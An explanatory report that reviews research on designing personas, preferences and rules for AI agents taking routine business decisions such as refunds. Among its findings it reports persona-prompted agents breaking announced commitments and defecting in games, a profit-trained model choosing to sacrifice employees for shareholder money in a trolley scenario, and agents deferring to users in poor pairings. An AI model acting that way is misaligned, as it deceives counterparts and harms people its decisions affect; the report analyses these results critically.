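# Designing the personality of AI agents that take routine business decisions: the case for, the case against, and the evidence on reliability

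## What personality engineering is, and what makes a routine decision reliable

Personality engineering means deliberately setting an AI agent's traits, manner and dispositions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write text, for example by looking up an order, refunding a card payment or closing a complaint. Companies now use such agents for routine decisions, which are frequent choices with little at stake in each case, such as giving a small refund, reordering stock or routing an insurance claim. Many companies try to make these decisions reliable by telling the agent what character it has. Whether that works depends on how a language model acquires a character and on what "reliable" means for a decision made thousands of times a month.

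### Where an agent's personality comes from

Language models show patterns of behaviour that people read as personality, although they have no childhoods or inner motives, as Triantoro (2026) points out in *AIs have 'personalities'*. Triantoro separates the designed personality, which developers build in, from the perceived personality, which users experience. The two can differ. For example, customers may find a model cold when its makers intended it to be neutral. Developers can introduce the designed personality at four points.

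A model's developer sets much of its personality in training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this publicly with three small models. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona and trained the models to prefer answers that fitted the statements. They then trained them further on text in which the models described themselves and conversed in character.

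The company that deploys the model adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any case. These instructions are meant to override what a customer types. The part that describes who the agent is or what it is like is the persona prompt. Edits to it take effect at once. For example, xAI changed its Grok chatbot's prompt several times in one week of July 2025. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) note in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that most providers keep their prompts confidential.

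The company can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. According to *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (2026), prompts give immediate control over personality, while fine-tuning gives more stable traits. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) reports that prompted personalities tend to drift over a long conversation.

Lastly, someone with access to the model's internals can change its activity while it runs. The usual method finds a direction in that activity that goes with a trait, such as flattery, and pushes the activity along it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) did this at one layer of a model, using a number to set how hard to push and whether to push toward or away from the trait. It then recorded choices such as how many dollars the model shared in a money-splitting game. The technique doesn't change the trained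 weights, but *VSPO* (2026) warns that results depend heavily on the layer and the strength of the push, and that changing one trait can change others.

A retailer that rents a model from a large provider usually controls only the system prompt and perhaps some fine-tuning. So in business, designing a personality mostly means writing a persona prompt.

### Traits and rules of conduct

That writing can take two forms. A trait description, such as "You are cautious and fair-minded," lists dispositions without saying what to do. Rules of conduct, such as "Ask for a receipt before you refund," name actions. Both can be called a persona, but the difference matters when reading the evidence because rules of conduct are already a kind of procedure. If an agent with a persona made of such rules decides differently, the procedure may be the cause, and the company might have got the same result from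 a list of instructions with no character.

*Consistent but Biased* (2026) compared personas that included rules with personas made of traits alone, in simulated clinical decisions where an AI agent chaired a group of agents. An "avoidant" chair given rules drew the patient's family into the decision in 78 percent of runs, compared with 7.5 percent for one given traits alone and none for a neutral chair. The gap was smaller for the decision on whether to operate at once, where the avoidant traits alone produced 76 percent of the effect of the rules. A finding that "a persona" changed an agent's behaviour therefore does not by itself show whether traits or rules caused the change.

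An agent's manner is also distinct from whether its decisions are right. In Triantoro's example, a customer-service agent may write "I understand your frustration" before it issues a refund, but that doesn't show whether the refund was right.

### A refund agent, and what reliability means for it

A retailer might use an agent to decide refund requests under 100 dollars, about 10,000 of them a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and applies the refund policy. It then pays the refund, refuses it, or escalates the case, which means handing it to a person under conditions the retailer has stated.

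Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. For the refund agent, the retailer has to say whether a wrong refund is one that breaks the written policy or one that an experienced clerk would not have made. It also has to say which products, languages and types of customer the claim covers. Pan and colleagues want the affected parts tested again whenever the prompt, the model or a tool changes. A new adjective in the persona prompt would therefore require retesting.

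The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that match the reference (here, the decision the refund policy requires). Because an average like this hides a lot, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also scores consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately.

An agent is consistent if it does the same thing each time it gets the same case. If it gets a request right in a share *p* of repeated runs, Rabanser and colleagues score its outcome consistency on that request as (2*p* − 1)², then average over all requests. The score is 1 if the agent is always right or always wrong, and 0 if it is right half the time. Suppose the retailer takes 100 old requests, 50 of which the policy approves, and runs each one ten times. The invented figures below show how much accuracy and consistency can differ.

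| How the agent errs | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Approvals in 1,000 decisions (policy: 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in one run out of ten, on every request | 90% | 0.64 | 500 |
| Always right on 90 requests, always refuses ten valid ones | 90% | 1.00 | 400 |
| Approves everything | 50% | 1.00 | 1,000 |

The agent that makes an error in one run out of ten shows noise, which means its decisions vary when they should agree. The agent that always refuses the same ten valid requests shows bias, a systematic shift in one direction from a stated reference. Both agents have the same accuracy. The agent that approves everything is perfectly consistent but no more accurate than a coin flip.

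Noise is also harder to notice than one might expect. The noisy agent's approvals add up to exactly the right total, so a manager who watches monthly sums sees nothing amiss, while two customers with identical claims get opposite answers. Ordinary records won't reveal it either, because the agent decides each live request only once. The retailer has to rerun old cases to find out. (Even then, an agent that approves nearly everything will mostly agree with itself by luck, so researchers often report chance-corrected agreement, which removes the agreement that the overall shares of each answer would produce anyway.)

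Robustness is stability under changes that should not matter. A customer who writes "I want my money back" and one who writes "please refund this order" have made the same request. If an agent decides 90 percent of requests correctly in their original wording and 81 percent after a paraphrase, its robustness to wording on Rabanser and colleagues' measure is 81/90, or 0.90. A robust agent can still adapt its tone to the customer. Pedro Varela of the consultancy Slalom, interviewed in ITPro's *Does your AI need a psychologist?*, would separate "flexibility in expression from stability in standards".

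An agent is predictable if people can tell which of its decisions are likely to be wrong. This requires calibration, meaning that about 80 percent of the decisions to which the agent assigns 80 percent confidence turn out right. It also requires discrimination, meaning that the agent assigns higher confidence to right decisions than to wrong ones. An agent that reports 90 percent confidence on every request and gets 90 percent of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the retailer find the bad cases. If its confidence instead drops to 60 percent when the order record contradicts the customer, the retailer can escalate every decision below a threshold such as 70 percent.

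Pan and colleagues count an escalation of this kind as a success, but they count a correct decision that follows invalid reasoning as a failure of the system. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, may or may not show what drove the answer.

Safety here means only how often the agent breaks a constraint and how much harm follows. The 100-dollar ceiling limits the loss from any one wrong payment, but it doesn't limit the harm if the agent discloses a customer's address to a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare, serious failures.

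They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one of them a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. They ran each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. Across those releases, reliability improved only slightly overall and moderately on the customer-service tasks. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled failed tool calls and reformatted data well, but many handled reworded instructions poorly. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation at the service desk. The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the violations, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution, but this test is about as close to the refund agent as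 published testing comes.

### Why small decisions matter in bulk

An agent that decides 10,000 requests a month for refunds under 100 dollars makes 200 wrong decisions a month, or 2,400 a year, even if its error rate is only 2 percent.

Their direction matters as much as their number. Say the average request is for 50 dollars. If each of the 200 errors is equally likely to be a wrongful payment or a wrongful refusal, the two kinds nearly balance, and the typical gap between them is about 14 requests, or 700 dollars. If the agent has a lenient disposition and all 200 errors are wrongful payments, the retailer loses 10,000 dollars every month. A strict disposition saves the retailer the same sum at the expense of 200 customers with valid claims. (The balancing, in any case, happens only in the retailer's books. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses gains nothing from a stranger's undeserved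 refund.)

Human staff have dispositions too, but a team of twenty clerks will usually include both lenient and strict people, whose leanings partly cancel out. One agent with one persona prompt decides all 10,000 cases with the same leaning. This is the main reason to worry more about bias in an automated process than in a human one, even when the error rate is the same.

Adding a second agent to check the first does not necessarily help. If two agents each err on 2 percent of 10,000 monthly requests, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same request about four times a month. But Pan and colleagues report evidence that agents built on the same model strongly tend to fail together, so their error rates can't simply be multiplied. In the extreme case, where the checking agent makes all the same errors as the agent it checks, both will be wrong on 200 requests a month.

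### How far companies have gone

Use of agents is growing, mostly in large firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among organisations with more than 1 billion dollars in revenue, 40 percent were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. Across the whole sample, the highest share for any single function was 12 percent, in IT.

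These figures count all uses of agents, including those that don't hand over decisions, such as writing code for a programmer to check. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, has asked more directly about decisions. In a November 2025 Gartner survey of 250 executives, cited by Ivey Business School, 17 percent said their organisations used AI tools to assist with decisions, 32 percent expected to do so within three years, and over a quarter expected AI systems to decide and act independently of people. Gartner's *Survey Reveals 80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability Overhauls* (2026) reports similar expectations among 469 chief executives and other senior executives. Of these, 32 percent foresaw tools that assist human decisions and 27 percent foresaw operating mainly without human intervention, while 54 percent described their current automation as limited to specific tasks.

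Expectations are weak evidence of adoption, and people who work closer to the software have sounded less eager. In mid-2025, only 15 percent of the 360 IT application managers Gartner surveyed were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight (*Survey Finds Just 15% of IT Application Leaders Are Considering*, 2025). That survey is more than a year old, and the share has quite possibly risen. Together, the surveys suggest that many large companies plan for a fully unattended refund agent and a minority already run one.

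### A term from marketing

"Personality engineering" is mostly a term used by vendors and consultants. In 2024 MediaPost's *Suleyman Leads Microsoft AI To Engineer Personality* used similar words to describe Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman's plans for consumer assistants. The business use owes much to Amdocs, which supplies software to telecoms companies. Its marketing chief, Gil Rosen, called for "personality engineering" at a meeting with analysts. HFS Research's *CMOs, forget prompt engineering—adopt personality engineering* repeated the call and advised marketing chiefs to leave functionality to the engineers and take charge of identity, tone and emotion. Deloitte sells a comparable service under the name "botsonality".

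In this first form, the idea had little to do with whether a refund is correct. Sieu's *Personality Engineering* (2026), written for Amdocs, extends it to how agents make decisions. It argues that every deployed agent already has a personality, produced by the choice of model, prompts, data and testing, whether or not anyone designed it. BCG's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity, Not Just Instructions* goes further and proposes that agents decide and manage trade-offs according to corporate values. Sieu's point about undesigned personality is plausible, but the accompanying figures are about customers who dislike robotic chatbots and don't show whether a designed character makes decisions more accurate or consistent.

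Researchers mostly write about personas, personality traits or, for the work of Maiya and colleagues, character training, and the evidence on decisions appears under those terms. MIT Sloan's *What is personality pairing?* defines a related idea, matching an agent's traits to those of the person it works with. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) is a rare academic paper that uses the vendors' term, "personality engineering", but applies it to selecting training data to produce a wanted profile, and its findings rest on a single small model.

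### Three views of how to get reliable decisions

One view is that a company should design the agent's personality, because some character will affect every case the instructions don't foresee. Another is that the company should specify the agent's preferences and goals instead of its personality, such as how much it will pay to keep a customer whose claim looks doubtful. The most restrictive view is that the company should confine the agent with fixed rules, limited authority and escalation to people. Pan and colleagues describe this as specifying the agent's work as a company would for a junior operator and restricting its permissions as it would for an untrusted account.

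## The case for giving an agent a designed personality

Software vendors and consultants make most of the case for designing an agent's personality, and some academic researchers support parts of it. They argue that every language model already has leanings, so a company that leaves them alone has in effect accepted them. Developers, they say, can measure these leanings and adjust them in plain language that managers can read and edit. They also argue that a general disposition guides the agent in cases that no rule covers, and that an agent whose manner suits its human colleagues works better with them.

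### Leanings that come with the model

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that gives psychological tests to language models, reports that modern models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, three of the widely used "Big Five" personality traits. Early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which the review attributes to uncurated training text. The default personality has therefore changed a good deal between generations of models, without any input from the companies that rent them.

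Suppose the retailer's policy allows refunds for items that arrive damaged, and a customer writes that the box was crushed but the kettle inside works. The policy doesn't settle the case, but the agent will still pay or refuse, and it will probably lean the same way in similar cases. If 300 of the 10,000 monthly requests are like this, at 50 dollars each, then 15,000 dollars in refunds would depend every month on a leaning nobody designed. Sieu's claim that leaving a personality undesigned is itself a design decision is most convincing in cases like this.

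The retailer could accept the argument so far and still not use a persona. It could instead write a rule about crushed boxes, or tell the agent how much a satisfied customer is worth. The case for a persona therefore depends on the rest of the argument.

### Plain language and unforeseen cases

One practical advantage of a designed personality is that a head of customer service who has never trained a model can read an instruction such as "give the customer the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is balanced", disagree with it, and change it the same afternoon. Deloitte's *Your AI has a personality, whether you consciously design it or not* describes sessions in which clients define an agent's personality in three layers. A core identity covers values and ethical boundaries, an expression layer covers tone and formatting, and an adaptive layer covers how the agent adjusts to the channel,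 the customer's history and the urgency of the case. Most of this concerns manner, but some of it would affect decisions. For example, Deloitte has clients decide, as part of the core identity, whether the agent should ask first or solve first, and a refund agent that solves first may pay before it has asked for a photograph.

Sieu wants companies to write down personality principles and build prompts that apply them in edge cases as well as in polished demonstrations. This matters more, Sieu argues, when a company runs many agents across sales, support and operations, because their personalities can conflict. Sieu also warns against adding warm phrases without changing what the agent does. Customers who read "I understand how hard this is" and then get no help may end up more frustrated than if the agent had sounded robotic.

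For routine decisions, the best argument for a designed personality is probably that it could help an agent handle cases the rules don't anticipate. A rulebook can cover crushed boxes, late parcels and missing parts, but some customers will always have other problems. If a man orders a suit for a funeral and it arrives the day after, a sensible clerk might give him a refund even though the policy refunds late deliveries only after five days. Deloitte compares designing an agent to taking on a new colleague, whom a company checks for cultural fit and trains to represent it. Supporters hope that a well-chosen character will carry over to new situations in the same way.

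The words in a persona prompt that apply to the most cases also give the least guidance on how to decide each one. "Fair-minded" could mean fair to the man with the suit or fair to the customers who accepted the five-day limit, so a manager can't tell from the prompt what the agent will do about the suit.

### Measuring and adjusting traits

Supporters of designed personalities argue that developers can measure what a persona prompt does. Their main evidence is *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Gregory Serapio-García, Luning Sun, Peter Romero and colleagues at Cambridge and Google DeepMind. The researchers gave personality tests to 18 models and checked the results for reliability and validity, as psychologists do with tests on people. A test is reliable in this sense if its items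 give results that agree with one another, and valid if it measures the trait it claims to measure.

The preprint *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that personality measurements were reliable and valid for some models under specific prompts, with stronger evidence for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions. The researchers could also use prompts to shift the personality expressed in a model's text along chosen dimensions to mimic particular human profiles. This is good evidence that the traits can be measured and adjusted, at least in what the models write.

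However, "reliable" has a narrower meaning here than it has for the retailer. An agent could give coherent answers to twenty questions about agreeableness and still decide the same refund request differently on Monday and Tuesday. Serapio-García warns in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks under the same prompts.

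*Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (Besta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) used a more popular but less respected scheme, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types along four axes, such as Thinking versus Feeling. The researchers acknowledge that psychologists have criticised its validity. They wrote a prompt for each type and had the small model GPT-4o mini take a 60-item online personality test, answering each item five times. The types separated clearly on three of the four axes and less clearly on Sensing versus Intuition. But the test prompts also included four example answers that fitted the intended type, so some of the separation may come from the examples rather than the persona.

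### When the agent makes the choice

Besta and colleagues also tested agents' choices, which are more relevant to refunds than questionnaire answers are. They had GPT-4o agents play repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do moderately well if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator does better. Before each round the agents exchanged one message, and the researchers told them they didn't have to keep their word.

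Agents with a Thinking persona defected in roughly 90 percent of rounds, and agents with a Feeling persona in about 50 percent. Introverted agents did what they had announced about 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for extraverted ones. Changing the persona alone produced these large differences, and it affected actions with payoffs as well as tone.

Besta and colleagues also describe the Thinking agents as more stable, because they switched strategy about half as often as the Feeling agents. They recommend such agents for settings that need a steady strategy, such as structured negotiations. This stability is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that defects in nine rounds out of ten has few chances to switch. Its consistency is a result of its bias toward defecting, much as the refund agent is consistent because it approves everything.

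*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a much larger set of unsupervised choices, from a competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT ran in February 2025. People from more than 40 countries each wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent. The agents then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times, over the sale of a chair, a rental contract or a job offer. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4.5, score every prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth, and separately for how much it emphasised dominance. One researcher rated a subset by hand as a check.

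In negotiations, agents with warm prompts reached more deals. Agents with dominant prompts won more points when they reached a deal, but created less joint value. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent named "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much. "Therapist 2.0" did well on every measure. Its prompt included the line "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist", but also instructed it to use what it learned by listening to extract as much value as it could.

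Warm prompts and good results went together in the competition, but that doesn't show that warmth produced the results. The participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who thought of warmth may have written better prompts in other respects. The overall winner, "NegoMate", owed its success largely to a procedure. Its prompt told it to analyse its role, rank its goals, set a walk-away price and compare strategies before it began negotiating. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile or higher for value claimed, value created and the other side's satisfaction. Those instructions are rules of conduct, so its success supports the case for careful procedures at least as much as the case for a designed personality.

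The result is also hard to apply to refunds. Curhan told Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway. A customer seeking a refund from a retailer is usually in that position. A high rate of agreement is also not a sensible goal for a refund agent, because the agent could reach it by paying every claim.

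### Agents that suit their colleagues

The most careful experiment that supporters cite is about teamwork. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 1,258 people with agents built on GPT-4o and asked each pair to make display ads for a real think tank in 40 minutes. The agent could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad. The researchers randomly set each of the agent's Big Five traits to high or low, giving 32 possible personalities. The participants took a ten-item test of the same traits beforehand. The pairs made 7,266 ads, and 1,168 other people rated the ads' text and images, and their own likelihood of clicking, on seven-point scales.

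Some combinations did better. Extraverted people wrote better text with extraverted agents, and conscientious people made better text and images with conscientious ones. But the three largest effects on overall quality were all declines:

| Person | Agent | Effect on ad quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | −0.39 |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | −0.29 |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | −0.26 |

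The largest of these effects is nearly 0.6 of a point on the seven-point scale. Because the analysis scores each human trait from 0 to 1, the figures compare people at opposite ends of the scale, and most people would see a smaller difference. With 25 combinations, one or two would look significant by chance, so Ju and Aral corrected for this. After the correction, no pairing had a significant effect on the quality of teamwork as participants judged it.

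Ju and Aral then ran 1,152 of the ads on X. Ads whose text was rated one standard deviation higher had a 7.0 percent higher click-through rate. They multiplied this by the largest pairing effect and estimated that avoiding the worst match would yield about 2.7 percent more clicks. That figure is a rough guide to size, because it is the product of two estimates and mixes overall quality with text quality.

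Two details make the result awkward to apply. Averaged over all the people, conscientious agents produced worse text than careless ones, although conscientiousness is probably the first trait a manager would ask for. And the persona prompts barely changed what the agents wrote. On measures built to detect each trait, high and low agents differed by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a message from a "high" agent would outscore one from a "low" agent about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Ju and Aral take the experiment as evidence that one line of prompting can considerably affect later results. That may be right, but a designer would then struggle to predict the effect from the prompt, and Ju and Aral concede that they could not fully predict which pairings would be good or bad.

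People may also prefer an agent that is a poor match for them. In Eder, Lechner and Jakesch's *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 1,000 people talked to assistants with assigned personalities and opinions, and consistently preferred those that shared their opinions. Yet in the chat logs of their three worst pairings, Ju and Aral found that the agents had questioned people slightly less and taken direction slightly more. A supervisor who reviews the refund agent's escalated cases might enjoy working with an agent that always agrees, and make worse decisions as a result.

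### A chosen appetite for risk

An article in Observer applies the idea of a good match to trading, where the agent acts on its own. Human traders differ in patience, appetite for risk and response to stress, so the article argues that no single agent can suit them all and that designers should offer agents with distinct temperaments. One might trade rarely and put stability first, while another might accept bigger swings. Users who pick an agent with a familiar temperament can anticipate what it will do, which makes them more likely to trust it. The article adds that patient strategies proved more resilient in testing, but gives no data.

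Predictability is a benefit, and a user who chooses a cautious agent gives some indication of the losses they will accept. But most of the decisions that the article assigns to temperament can be specified as numbers, including how often to trade, how strong a signal to wait for, and how far the portfolio may fall before the agent changes course. "Stop trading after a 10 percent loss" is more exact than "you are cautious", and anyone can check whether the agent followed it. In trading, a persona may therefore be little more than a convenient name for a group of settings.

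The trader also chooses the temperament of an agent that handles their own money. If a retailer gives its refund agent a low tolerance for fraud risk, much of the cost falls on honest customers who have little evidence for their claims and had no say in the choice.

### Who has a stake in the argument

Ju and Aral disclose in their paper that they co-founded Pairium, which provides AI personalisation services. Ju also co-wrote the negotiation study, for which OpenAI supplied access to its models. Deloitte and Amdocs, where Sieu works, sell persona design to companies. These interests don't make the findings wrong. Ju and Aral also registered their plans in advance and posted their data, which makes selective reporting harder. The interests matter more in how others present the results.

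MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026) lists the helpful pairings among its key findings but mentions the harmful ones, which had the largest effects, only in the body of the text. It also attributes a lower cost per click to better text, but the published paper links it to better images. Deloitte cites a 2025 version of the experiment to claim that extraverted agents improved the work of Latin American people and worsened that of East Asian people, and it tells global brands to adjust their personas by culture. The published paper treats differences by country of origin as exploratory.

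### The main objection, and the best reply

Most of this evidence does not come from agents deciding routine cases alone. The Cambridge framework deals with test scores and the style of generated text. In the advertising experiment, a person decided what to submit. Deloitte also cites research on more than 57,000 chatbot interactions at a telecoms company. Giving the bot a personality that matched the customer's led to more purchases and longer conversations, but neither result shows whether the bot made correct decisions. Agents did act alone in the games and the negotiations, but neither had a policy for judging whether a decision was right or wrong.

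Supporters' best reply is that a persona might do no harm where the refund policy is clear and still affect the agent's decisions where the policy gives no answer, which is where the company needs to guide it. The reply draws on Besta and colleagues, who found that personas hardly changed performance on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and suggest that such tasks leave too little room for judgement. The Prisoner's Dilemma results show that the effect can be large when a situation leaves the choice open. According to the review of psychometric research, Serapio-García and colleagues found that the traits models reported after prompting could predict their performance on a later task. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) compares models with and without a personality prompt and calls for safety tests that take personality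 into account. Supporters can fairly add that a company that keeps the default personality usually has no better evidence for that choice.

This reply makes it plausible that a persona can change decisions as well as tone, but it doesn't show that the changes are improvements. To know whether a generous persona handles crushed boxes better, the retailer must first decide what the right answer is, and it can then put that answer in the prompt. The persona would then matter only in cases nobody has thought of, which are also the hardest to test in advance. The retailer could partly test its effect by collecting 50 unusual requests from past years, having experienced clerks decide them, and running the agent on each one repeatedly with and without the persona. None of the experiments above made that comparison.

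## The case for specifying preferences and goals instead of traits

A company could specify how the agent should weigh the interests its decisions affect, rather than specify its character. For the refund agent, these interests are mainly the retailer's money and the fair treatment of customers. The company would then check whether the agent's choices reflect those weights, much as an economist infers from purchases how much a shopper values quality over price. Economists, who have done most of the research behind this view, call priorities inferred this way revealed preferences.

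A single number can specify much of how a refund agent should decide. Suppose a retailer loses 50 dollars when it pays an invalid claim, and judges that refusing a valid one does 150 dollars' worth of harm, counting lost business and the unfairness to the customer. If the chance that a claim is valid is *p*, refusing it has an expected cost of 150*p*, and paying it has an expected cost of 50(1 − *p*). The agent should therefore pay whenever *p* is above 0.25. The retailer can test whether it does by giving it old requests with evidence of varying strength. If the agent pays only when the chance of validity reaches 60 percent, it is acting as though a wrongful refusal cost about 33 dollars rather than 150. The retailer could not calculate such a gap for an agent instructed only to be "fair-minded".

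### What changes in the principal-agent problem

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates decisions to another, the agent, whose interests differ. A human clerk, for example, might refund a doubtful claim to end an unpleasant phone call. Firms pay to supervise their staff (monitoring costs) and to align their interests with the firm's, for example with stock options (bonding costs). The alignment is never perfect, so firms still lose something, which economists call the residual loss.

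Foster and Rawski argue in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values* that all three costs change when the agent is an AI system, because people design its preferences. The firm audits the system's decision logic instead of supervising a person. It spends money up front on building its preferences into the system, and needs no stock options. The residual loss comes from how imprecisely the firm transferred its values rather than from a clerk's self-interest. "You can't pay the (AI) model to care," Foster told Ivey Business School, but he thinks a firm can train it to handle trade-offs as the firm wants. That training has to change the model's default leanings as well as add the firm's own preferences.

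A principal may also fail to say what it wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it. The fault lies in the instruction, since the agent has no contrary preference. Similarly, a refund agent told only to reduce the cost of refunds could refuse every request.

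### Putting a firm's values into a formula

Foster and Rawski represent a firm's values with a utility function, a formula that gives each possible decision a score:

U = (Σ θᵢ · Wᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*U* is an option's score, and the firm prefers the option with the highest score. *W* is the welfare of group *i* in dollars: shareholders' profit, employees' pay above the least they would accept, consumers' gain from buying below the most they would pay, or benefits to society. Σ means summing over these four groups. *θ* (theta) is the weight the firm gives to each group, and the four weights sum to 1. *ρ* (rho) sets how readily a gain for one group makes up for a loss to another.

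One of their scenarios shows what *ρ* does. The agent had to choose a wage that affected only shareholders and employees. A wage of 7.07 dollars gave shareholders 2,029 dollars and employees 446, while a wage of 8.19 dollars gave them 1,486 and 989. Both pairs add up to 2,475, so if *ρ* is 1 and the two groups have equal weights, the firm is indifferent between them. If *ρ* is 0.5, the formula adds the square roots of the two amounts, which total 66.2 for the lower wage and 70.0 for the higher one, so the firm prefers the more even split. A firm that cares only about profit picks 7.07 dollars, the lowest wage on offer, whatever the value of *ρ*.

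The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios of this kind and had the agent choose among two to five options in each. A scenario varied the wage, the price and quantity, or spending on public benefits, and listed what every option would give each group.

They then estimated the weights from the choices. Their statistical model, a multinomial logit, assumes that the agent picks an option with a probability proportional to exp(*U*), so options with higher scores are more likely to be picked but not certain to be. The estimates are the values of *θ* and *ρ* that make the recorded choices most probable. An agent that often picks higher wages at the shareholders' expense will get a larger estimated weight on employees.

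### From default preferences to trained ones

The agent in all three studies was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In Study 1 it received no information about the firm's industry or aims. In Study 2 the system prompt gave it an industry and a strategic objective suited to a profit-maximising firm, a "symmetric" firm that values all four groups, or a non-profit. In Study 3, Foster and Rawski fine-tuned a separate copy for each type of firm, using 10,000 scenarios per copy. Each training example contained two answers, one justifying the option with the highest utility and the other justifying a different option, and the training made the first kind of answer more likely. They tested the copies on scenarios not used in training.

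| Condition (training target in brackets) | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: no context | 0.339 | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.151 |
| Study 2: profit-maximising prompt | 0.573 | 0.414 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Study 3: trained for profit | 0.730 (1.00) | 0.268 (0) | 0.001 (0) | 0.001 (0) |
| Study 2: symmetric prompt | 0.340 | 0.422 | 0.114 | 0.124 |
| Study 3: trained for symmetry | 0.226 (0.25) | 0.287 (0.25) | 0.310 (0.25) | 0.177 (0.25) |
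| Study 2: non-profit prompt | 0.301 | 0.348 | 0.162 | 0.189 |
| Study 3: trained as non-profit | 0.138 (0) | 0.240 (0.40) | 0.352 (0.40) | 0.270 (0.20) |

Without context, the model gave employees and shareholders 72 percent of the weight. A retailer that used it unchanged would have an agent that gives little weight to consumers, the people asking for refunds.

The profit-maximising prompt raised the shareholder weight to 0.573, where pure profit-seeking would be 1.00. The increase came almost entirely from consumers and society. The paper describes the employee weight as falling, but in its figures the weight rises slightly, from 0.381 to 0.414, which could be due to chance. The symmetric prompt also fell short of its goal of balance, leaving employees with more than three times the weight of consumers, much as in Study 1.

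Foster told Ivey Business School that he had made the agents responsible for maximising shareholder profits, and that a model would acknowledge this duty and then write that paying the lowest acceptable wage was unethical. The prompts in the paper's appendix are less clear. The complete example for a profit-maximising firm instructs the agent to reduce costs and risks but also to consider the social and environmental effects of its choices, and finally to explain why the option with the highest shareholder return is best. The accompanying scenario then includes the instruction "You must balance the welfare of your stakeholders". A model that compromises between these instructions is hardly disobeying them. The result is better evidence that a corporate identity is a vague way to state a preference than that models resist clear orders.

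Training came closer to the targets, but it still missed most of them by more than chance would explain. The profit-trained model still had an estimated weight of 0.268 on employees. Random mistakes may account for some of that. Foster and Rawski's logit formula has no separate term for how erratic the agent is, so random mistakes on wage questions would pull the estimated shareholder and employee weights closer together even if the agent gave employees no weight.

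The comparison between prompting and training is also uneven, because training used the exact weights and the prompts never mentioned them. None of the three studies tested a system prompt that simply says a dollar to the customer counts as much as a dollar to the firm, though a retailer would want to know the result. The studies also recorded only one decision per scenario, so they measure the direction of the agent's choices but not whether it would choose the same way on a second run.

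### Side effects of training for profit

Foster and Rawski also gave the models two exploratory tests. In the first, a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley was about to destroy a box containing 10,000 dollars of shareholder profit, and pulling a lever would divert the trolley towards two "poorly performing employees" tied up on another track. The profit-trained model pulled the lever in all 20 runs. The original model and the other two trained models never did.

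Each model also completed the Short Dark Tetrad, a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, 100 times. Compared with the original model, the profit-trained model scored higher on psychopathy, and the non-profit model scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism. No model differed from the original on sadism.

The trolley result is alarming, but it comes from one question asked with the randomness set almost to zero, so 20 identical answers are not much stronger evidence than one. The questionnaire results rely on the model's description of itself. They also come from 12 comparisons with no correction for their number, so there is nearly an even chance of at least one false positive if the comparisons are independent. Foster overstates this evidence when he warns Ivey that changing how a model treats profit gives it "psychopathic tendencies". But his advice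 to keep a copy of the original model and compare it with the trained one is sensible and takes little work.

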